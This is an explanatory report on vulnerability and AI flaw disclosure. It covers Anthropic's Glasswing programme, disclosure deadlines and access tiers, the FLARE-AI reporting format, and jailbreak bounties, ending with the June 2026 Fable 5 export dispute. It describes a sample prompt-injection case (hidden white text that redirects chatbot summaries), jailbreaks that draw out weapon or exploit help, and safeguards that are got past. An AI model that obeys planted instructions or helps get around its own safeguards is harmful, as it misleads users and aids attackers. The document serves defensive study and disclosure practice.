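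Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), a press release from Josh Gottheimer's office dated 18 May, presents the change as a response to the letter. But Quartz reported that Anthropic had begun sending partners the new terms the week before, so the letter probably didn't cause the change, though it may have drawn public attention to it. Anthropic said it revised the terms because the programme had matured.

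Partners may now disclose their participation and share findings, tools, best practices and code. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other firms, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners must follow responsible disclosure standards, which in effect means coordinated disclosure. Access to the model remains restricted.

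These terms no longer prohibit sharing, but they leave the decision to each partner, so the bank may warn the hospital but does not have to. "Responsible disclosure" also does not specify when a partner may publish. One partner could publish after CERT/CC's 45 days and another after Project Zero's 90, and both could reasonably say they had complied.

### From discovery to repair

By early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. Anthropic based this figure on a survey of some of its partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many bugs they had patched.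 Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the partners' repair rate.

More information is public about a separate effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. Its models identify possible vulnerabilities, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge their severity and write reports for each project's maintainers. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

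| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported bugs went through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of these may be false alarms, so the reported bugs are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. The confirmed total also includes bugs that someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

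Human review and patching limit how quickly bugs are fixed. Reviewers had checked about 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the bugs reported to them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave totals of 1,596 bugs reported and 97 fixed in early June. From then until November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more bugs and maintainers patched 532 more, or almost seven new reports for every patch. Maintainers had not had time to patch some of the most recently reported bugs, but the backlog of unpatched bugs was clearly growing.

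The fix rate depends on which total is used. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get 0.6%. The 5,087 findings reported to maintainers are a fairer base, since maintainers could hardly have fixed bugs they hadn't been told about. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard lists 629 patches. Even by the dashboard's count, about seven in eight reported bugs have no known patch. Cornelißen compared the criticism with the dashboard and found that some of it held up and some rested on a misreading.

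Companies with paid security staff may be coping better. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Glasswing having contributed, but the count doesn't show how many of those bugs the programme found. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

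### What happens to a fixed embargo

Anthropic's policy set a 90-day deadline for publishing the bugs it reports, but the company did not always meet it. In June, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days but did not say how many reports were overdue. Project Zero, by contrast, has published unpatched bugs when their deadlines passed.

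Anthropic had a sensible reason to hesitate. Publishing hundreds of unpatched bugs in volunteer-maintained software would expose users without giving the volunteers more time to fix the bugs. The study by Arora and colleagues found that publication made vendors patch faster, but a company can move engineers from other work, which isn't an option for a volunteer with thirty reports and one free evening a week.

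A disclosure deadline applies only to bugs the finder has reported. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a large batch to one project. This protects maintainers but leaves a backlog with no deadline. In November, nearly 33,000 candidate bugs had not reached a maintainer. Many may be false alarms or duplicates, but another group with a similar model could find the real ones.

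Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the bug, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. The ledger held 7,349 entries in November. It makes altering a finding later harder for Anthropic, but it does not prove when Anthropic discovered the bug, because the listed dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

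One way to clear the backlog is to let maintainers do the checking. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free and sends its findings directly to maintainers who sign up. VulnCheck reported that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. That differs sharply from the 94% that outside firms confirmed on the dashboard. The two figures come from different findings and different judges, but the curl result suggests how much sorting human reviewers had been doing for maintainers.

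### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

Anthropic responded to the growth in AI-found bugs by shortening its deadlines. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish high- and critical-severity bugs after 30 days and all others after 45. It will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30.

| Policy | Ordinary deadline | Extension | Bugs under attack | Wait between patch and full details |
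|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, by severity | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 30 days |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 30 days |

Google's trial of early announcements also covers Big Sleep, its AI system for finding bugs. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a looser policy for bugs that the company finds in other people's software, with an open-ended disclosure timeline by default. A maintainer could therefore receive reports of the same bug from all three companies, each with a different expectation about when the bug will become public.

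Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity bug on 15 January 2027. If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic would turn to a coordinator on 30 January and publish on 14 February. A maintainer making progress could ask for an extension to 28 February. Under the old rule, the deadline would have been 15 April. The severity rating now matters more because a medium rating adds 15 days. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's assessment, so an overworked maintainer has a reason to rate a borderline bug as medium.

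Anthropic justifies the change on two grounds. Models can help write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The second reason is stronger, since secrecy achieves little against attackers who would soon find the bug anyway. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not give the rate, which one would need to choose between 30 days and 60.

Evidence of attacks is still inconclusive. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. Of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities it examined in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 14, about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. These figures give little support to fears of a sudden wave of attacks, but they are weak evidence about bugs that remain secret, because attacks are hard to match to vulnerabilities with no public record.

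The patch figures are hard to reconcile with the first argument, about faster fixes. Maintainers still have to test a suggested patch, release it and deal with whatever it breaks. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the overdue bugs had already stayed unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines also exclude findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to them.

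A fixed embargo can still work at this scale for a vendor with enough staff. For volunteer projects, the number of open reports matters as much as the length of the embargo. Limiting a project's open reports across all finders would address this more directly than a shorter deadline, but it would require AI companies to coordinate their queues. Anthropic's agreements on pace cover only its own reports.

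### Three tiers of access

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its other models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that access is restricted because the abilities that help a team find and fix a vulnerability also help someone exploit it. The generally available models can still review code and patch known bugs, but their safeguards block most other security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current terms.

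| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

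Individuals prove their identity with a government document. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit, full membership of FIRST or a recognised testing accreditation. Approval therefore depends partly on credentials that other bodies issue, and another AI company could accept the same ones. A company with several Claude accounts must apply separately for each, and approval does not cover work for clients without further permission.

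Anthropic decides who enters the two lower tiers and reviews each applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier, in collaboration with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic may reject an organisation that it cannot verify, that a government could compel to hand over access, or that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and by default it keeps users' data to look for misuse.

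Anthropic tested its safeguards at different access levels with 50 attempts at simulated multistage attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt for users outside the programme. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded, which Todd says is the same success rate as with no safeguards. Vetting users who move from Defense to Red Team Access therefore has to provide most of the protection against misuse. The test did not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, which Anthropic warns will sometimes happen.

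### Who should decide on access

A developer has practical advantages in controlling access to its own model. It can watch how people use the model, change the safeguards and end access within minutes. Anthropic also expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in only two months. An outside board would need the company's cooperation to do any of this. Speed mattered because Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and restricting access gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack an equivalent model.

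The case against is that the developer has its own interests, since it sells the model, chooses which companies get early protection and can learn about weaknesses in their products. Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* that an exclusive consortium of this kind could break competition law, and calls for regulatory oversight. Government involvement only partly checks the company, and it gives a foreign grid operator reason to worry that its access depends on relations with Washington. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access to one Mythos model for a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

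Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. The October tiers left the decisions with Anthropic and the US government. An independent body would have to pay for expert reviewers and protect a list of unpatched bugs that would be very attractive to attackers, and it might take weeks to answer requests that Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

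Anthropic is well placed to run the model and stop misuse, but it has no special claim to judge appeals from organisations it has refused or to decide when its own overdue reports should become public. An independent body could make those decisions without controlling the model. It could also see when several AI companies were sending reports to the same volunteer, which none of them can see alone.

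## FLARE-AI: one report format for many recipients

Project Glasswing sends reports from an AI company to the maintainers of ordinary software. Reports about AI systems mostly go the other way, from outside researchers and users to AI companies, each with its own form. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website where someone can describe a flaw once and prepare a single report for several companies, coordinators and public databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a demonstration version on 1 July 2026 and estimated that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms.

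### Two earlier proposals

The project grew partly out of a 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues for "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend coordinated disclosure to bias and other faults that security staff do not regard as vulnerabilities. One difficulty is that people expect AI models to make mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, but a simple trick that gets any email past it is worth reporting.

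They proposed judging each report against the developer's own description of the model. Many developers publish a model card, a document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs. Under the proposal, developers would also use the card to state the model's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, including known weaknesses they do not plan to fix. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. For example, if the card for a malware detector set a target of flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless files, one false alarm would not be a flaw, but a false-alarm rate of 2% across a fair sample would be.

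The reporter would submit sample inputs and outputs. The developer would check whether these supported the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violated the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data before ruling. In 2024, organisers tried a similar arrangement with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

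Tying flaws to the model card gives developers considerable influence over what counts as a flaw, because a developer who promises little has little to answer for. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues proposed that once enough people used a model for some purpose, its card would have to cover that purpose.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, is mainly concerned with flaws that transfer from one AI system to another, since a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Its proposals, as summarised by Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, include a standard flaw report, safe harbour for good-faith researchers, and rewards for finding safety problems as well as security bugs. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who could help fix the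 flaw, from data providers to app developers. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and help with requests to extend it.

FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and part of the delivery system. It does not include an appeals panel or a body that sets publication dates.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

To design the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. Some security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

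The table shows seven of the 12 systems alongside FLARE-AI. The Bugcrowd and HackerOne platforms handle vulnerability reports for other companies. ATLAS is MITRE's collection of known attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database gathers news reports of AI failures.

| System | AI systems covered | Required answers | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
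| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The comparison and interviews revealed five problems. The most basic is that researchers struggle to find the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted flaw reports, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who found a form often could not tell what would happen to their report. Of the 12 systems, nine offer a way to make a problem public, eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports.

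Scope and vocabulary also differ. Google defines four kinds of prompt-based attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Some forms classify a problem by its technical type, others by the attacker's tactics or by the harm to people, and three have no classification. A conversion table can't fully reconcile these schemes, because a recipient can't work out a consequence such as "financial loss" from a cause such as "hidden instructions in a document", or the reverse.

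A third problem is how much information to collect. The forms range from seven fields to 53. Long forms help staff reproduce a flaw but discourage people from reporting it. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database and one of the 12 systems, found that long forms were a problem for almost all its early submitters. Short forms also become a burden when a researcher has to fill in several. Reporting one flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC through the forms in the table requires at least 30 answers.

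Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them all. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, because this affects which reports they handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this.

The last problem is that some output is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves it as evidence may be committing an offence. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting process, although Google has a separate channel for illegal content.

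The survey is good evidence of what the forms contained, mostly between July and September 2025. It doesn't show which forms worked best, because it didn't measure how many reports each received or how many led to repairs. At least ten of the 32 organisations consulted had staff or researchers among the paper's authors, so the consultation was less independent than it might appear. Most of the organisations were North American or European.

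### From three questions to a finished report

A reporter using FLARE-AI starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report falls under: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot that gives poor medical advice.

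The type determines which fields the reporter sees next. For example, someone reporting a hazard doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. The process has eight steps and up to 30 fields, but only six answers are required. Reporters can choose "unknown" when they don't know an answer, such as which model a product uses.

The following sample concerns two invented chatbots, Larch and Poppy. A one-page document contains an instruction to mention pineapples, written in a line of white text on a white background. A person can't see the instruction, but both chatbots often follow it.

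| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter (required) | R-104; no name or email address |
| Systems (required) | Larch 2.1, on its website; Poppy 5, through its programming interface |
| Classification (required) | No harm yet; open to misuse; no child sexual abuse material |
| Description (required) | Hidden text in a document changes the chatbot's summary |
| Impact (required) | Reputational: a reader could repeat a false summary |
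| Date and time (required) | 1 December 2026, 10:15 |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | Upload the attached document and request a summary |
| Success rate (optional) | Larch, 18 of 20 attempts; Poppy, 11 of 20 |
| Severity (optional) | Low for one reader; moderate if many people rely on such summaries |
| Publication plans (optional) | Conference talk in 30 days |

Academic researchers suggested the separate severity ratings for individuals and society, noting that a problem such as excessive flattery by a chatbot could seem minor in one conversation but do serious harm across millions. Longpre and colleagues require a reporter identifier but make contact details optional, so a code may be enough, though the design leaves this unsettled.

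FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read. Part of the file for the sample might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:name": "Hidden text changes a summary",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-12-01T10:15:00",
  "flare:aiSystem": [
    {"name": "Larch", "version": "2.1"},
    {"name": "Poppy", "version": "5"}
  ],
  "flare:severity": "low",
  "flare:classification": {
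    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:realWorldHarm": false
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-LD. JSON is a common way of writing labelled data as text, and LD, short for "linked data", ties the labels to shared definitions so that different programs interpret them the same way. The prefix "schema" marks terms from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for describing things on the web, and "flare" marks terms created for AI flaws. The full file includes a plain copy of the answers for recipients whose software cannot process linked data.

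In the last step, the website suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. For the sample, these would probably include both developers, CERT/CC and one or more public databases. Reporters can change the selection, or download the file and send it themselves.

Longpre and colleagues also describe software that converts a report into the formats of CERT/CC, AVID and other recipients. Conversion saves retyping, but it can't supply facts the reporter left out. CERT/CC's form requires 13 answers, so a report with only FLARE-AI's six compulsory answers would probably lead to further questions. The designers accept that some recipients will need to follow up, which is harder when the reporter is anonymous.

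### What FLARE-AI does not store or accept

By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report on its server, and reporters can create and download reports without identifying themselves. This is partly for security, because a central collection of unfixed flaws in many companies' products would be a valuable target for attackers. It also lets reporters control who receives the information.

However, keeping no records makes coordination harder. Security researchers who tested the form warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood recipients. They suggested that software group similar reports, but it can do this only if someone has kept the earlier ones. Senders also have no shared record of which developers have confirmed a flaw or whether an embargo still holds, both of which CERT/CC's Vultron protocol tracks. Longpre and colleagues describe connections through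 which recipients could retrieve reports in bulk and send status updates to reporters. These features would require storing at least some data, so FLARE-AI may have to give up some protection against theft to improve coordination.

The policy also does not protect copies that have already left the website. If a reporter sends a working attack to eight organisations, an attacker could steal it from any of them. The designers plan to encrypt transmission and vary the level of detail by recipient. Developers would receive the full technical account and incident databases only public information, so one report would in effect have a confidential tier and an open tier. The example file in the paper records when and through which channels the reporter intends to disclose the flaw, but it has no field for how widely a recipient may share the file. A Traffic Light Protocol label would be a simple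 way to add this information.

FLARE-AI handles child sexual abuse material separately because sending a report to several recipients could spread the material. If the reporter answers yes to the third opening question, FLARE-AI blocks the submission and shows guidance on contacting the appropriate authorities. It also shows warnings when someone selects a related category, such as harm to children, since reporters may not describe the problem in the expected terms.

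Child-safety experts had suggested sending the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, while the developer could receive a separate report identifying the model that had failed, with no images or prompts. FLARE-AI's complete block is safer for reporters and recipients, but the developer may learn of the failure later or not at all. A short report with fixed choices and no free text or attachments could reduce that delay without circulating the material.

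### Working connections and use since launch

Longpre and colleagues developed the system with input from CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and reported that several organisations had committed to connect to it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the demonstration at launch delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it gave the researcher a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. The researcher could therefore save time writing a report but still had to find each recipient's channel and send the file.

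The best-documented connection is with VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for vulnerability cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the intended process, in which staff from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security review a report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note. This connection is valuable because the staff can look for other products with the same weakness that the reporter might not know about.

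The project's team did not appear to have published any usage figures by early December 2026. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depended on AI companies choosing to engage. The designers fixed confusing terms and missing options found in sessions with security researchers, but the paper gives no figures for completion times, reporting rates or repair times, and does not compare the form with others.

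A fair test would randomly assign people reporting similar flaws to use either FLARE-AI or the companies' own forms. It could then compare how many affected developers received a usable report, how long each took to send a human reply, and how many fixed the flaw. Counting only submissions would be misleading, since an easier form could lead to many more reports without more fixes.

### The cost of easier reporting

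Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but sees managing a flood of minor reports as a serious challenge, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Software security already has this problem. In August, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company JFrog had found that 54 of 55 CVE entries from one online code repository described vulnerabilities AI had invented. The entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database.

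If someone uses a shared delivery system to send an invented flaw to ten organisations, ten teams may spend time checking it. Steps to reproduce a flaw are optional in FLARE-AI, but the standard report that Longpre and Appel described in 2025 included them, along with a recommendation to measure how often the bad output appears. Making those fields compulsory for everyone would exclude ordinary users who saw something worrying once. It would be better to accept such reports but require reproduction steps before sending one to several companies at once.

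Longpre and colleagues also worry that attackers could abuse the delivery system. The benefits of machine-readable reports depend on the recipient's resources. A large developer can write software that sends privacy problems to one team and security problems to another, but a company with five employees may just receive an email with an unfamiliar attachment. FLARE-AI's open code makes the form easier to adapt, but a small company still needs someone to maintain the connection and read the reports.

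FLARE-AI accepts every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident, so it avoids disputes over what counts as a flaw. That is sensible for a form that serves many organisations, but it leaves recipients to settle those disputes. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, illustrates the difficulty by distinguishing security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It applies the software practice of warning developers in advance to security vulnerabilities, which must be widely agreed to be undesirable and have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with model behaviour count as behavioural flaws instead.

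Recipients of a FLARE-AI report can all understand it and still disagree about whether to act on it. If someone reports that a chatbot flatters users who have dangerous delusions, one developer might treat this as a safety failure that needs urgent repair, another as a matter of style, and a coordinator as outside its remit. The 2024 proposal would at least have given the reporter a panel to appeal to, though every developer would first have had to accept the panel's authority.

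### Why recipients can still ignore a report

FLARE-AI cannot make a developer reply, repair a flaw or tell the public. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI redacted evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A standard file might have helped the company sort the message but would not have obliged it to answer. Developers may even have a reason not to acknowledge a report, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them.

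Software vendors face more pressure, mainly because finders such as Project Zero publish when a deadline passes. A FLARE-AI report can include the reporter's publication plans, but the reporter has to carry them out, and publishing a dangerous jailbreak may do more harm than waiting. The reporter can also send the report to CERT/CC, which can contact several companies and publish a note that leaves out the full attack. But CERT/CC can decline the case, and only one company issued a public statement in response to its 2025 jailbreak case.

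A common format doesn't override a non-disclosure agreement. A FLARE-AI report also doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report an incident, because the system doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators. In the United States, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress on 18 June, would create a government programme for reporting AI flaws, but reporting would be voluntary.

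Developers could make the format more useful by promising that a person will answer each complete report within, say, ten working days. That person would tell the reporter whether the company agrees that the flaw exists and when it expects to fix it. If the deadline passed without an answer, the reporter would know to ask a coordinator for help.

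## Jailbreak reports and the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

When a researcher reports a jailbreak to a developer, the developer's terms determine whom else the researcher may tell. Anthropic and OpenAI accept some jailbreak reports, mostly from people who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a new Anthropic model. The dispute led to a more open reporting channel and a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

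### What five developers allow

The strictest terms apply to universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. The table's entries for Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic's cyber programme are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 comparison of the companies' programmes.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can report | Telling other developers | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
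| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Approved applicants who sign an NDA | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Those that unlock hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed once both sides agree on a date |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal ones that pass a set biology test | Approved applicants who sign an NDA | Only with consent | Only with consent |
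| OpenAI's public safety programme | None, with possible exceptions | – | – | – |
| Google's AI reward programme | None; users can flag a reply inside the product | – | – | – |
| Meta's vulnerability programme | None | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | None; a separate email address takes model problems | – | – | – |

Researchers apply to Anthropic's biology bounty through HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biology questions and free access to its latest model with the current safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how accurate and detailed the model's answers are. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric at its sole discretion. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss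 any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

OpenAI used to run its biology bounty for limited periods, and the round for GPT-5.5 opened in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. An NDA covered every prompt, reply, finding and communication. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000, but kept the NDA.

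OpenAI also runs a public programme for safety problems, which it opened in March 2026. It covers problems such as text from an attacker that takes over someone's AI agent in at least half of attempts. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks but will consider rewarding other flaws that directly harm users and have a specific remedy. A dangerous jailbreak might qualify if OpenAI agreed that it had such a remedy. It would probably not receive a CVE identifier, because OpenAI (2025) reserves those for technical flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, puts the new maximum reward for an exceptional software vulnerability at more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

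Google's exclusion depends on who is harmed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover an attack that changes a victim's account but exclude making a model produce forbidden content in one's own session. Google's newer AI programme covers a similar range of attacks on users and systems, according to SecurityWeek. This approach suits account security, where the victim is another user. It fits poorly when a model produces instructions for a weapon, because the potential victims may never have used the product.

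Google asks people to report bad content inside the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for legal complaints. They could not describe a jailbreak method in either, and they received no acknowledgement after using the button.

Suppose a team finds a biology jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If the team submits it to Anthropic's bounty, an NDA requires the team to get Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI. Anthropic also invites jailbreak reports by email, without the NDA, but the team would then give up the reward and any clear legal protection. The team could report the jailbreak to Google using the thumbs-down button in Gemini.

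### Safe harbour and its gaps

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account suspension. Jailbreak researchers need one because probing a model for harmful output normally breaks the developer's usage policy.

Anthropic promises in its security bounty policy of May 2026 not to take legal action against researchers who, in its sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) similarly excludes adversarial testing of models but requests jailbreak reports detailed enough for staff to replicate the problem. A researcher has to do the excluded testing to supply that detail. The researcher could argue that the invitation implies permission, but would be relying on Anthropic to agree.

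Even for work clearly in scope, the promise covers only legal action by Anthropic. Anthropic could still suspend the researcher's account, and the promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company.

OpenAI dealt with part of this problem in its 2024 bounty terms. It refused to pay for jailbreaks but extended safe harbour to research on model problems if the research followed its policy. A developer can therefore protect jailbreak researchers without offering them a reward.

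Anthropic's security policies also allow more disclosure than its biology NDA. Under them, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish a vulnerability once both sides agree on timing, and promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. Someone who finds a way to steal user data from Anthropic can therefore warn OpenAI about a similar vulnerability, but a biology bounty participant who finds a universal jailbreak has to ask Anthropic before warning other companies.

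### From a jailbreak report to export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or replies. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin.

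People soon disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. After an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Separately, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models. It did so under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic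 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order and found that other public models could do the same things. It argued that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

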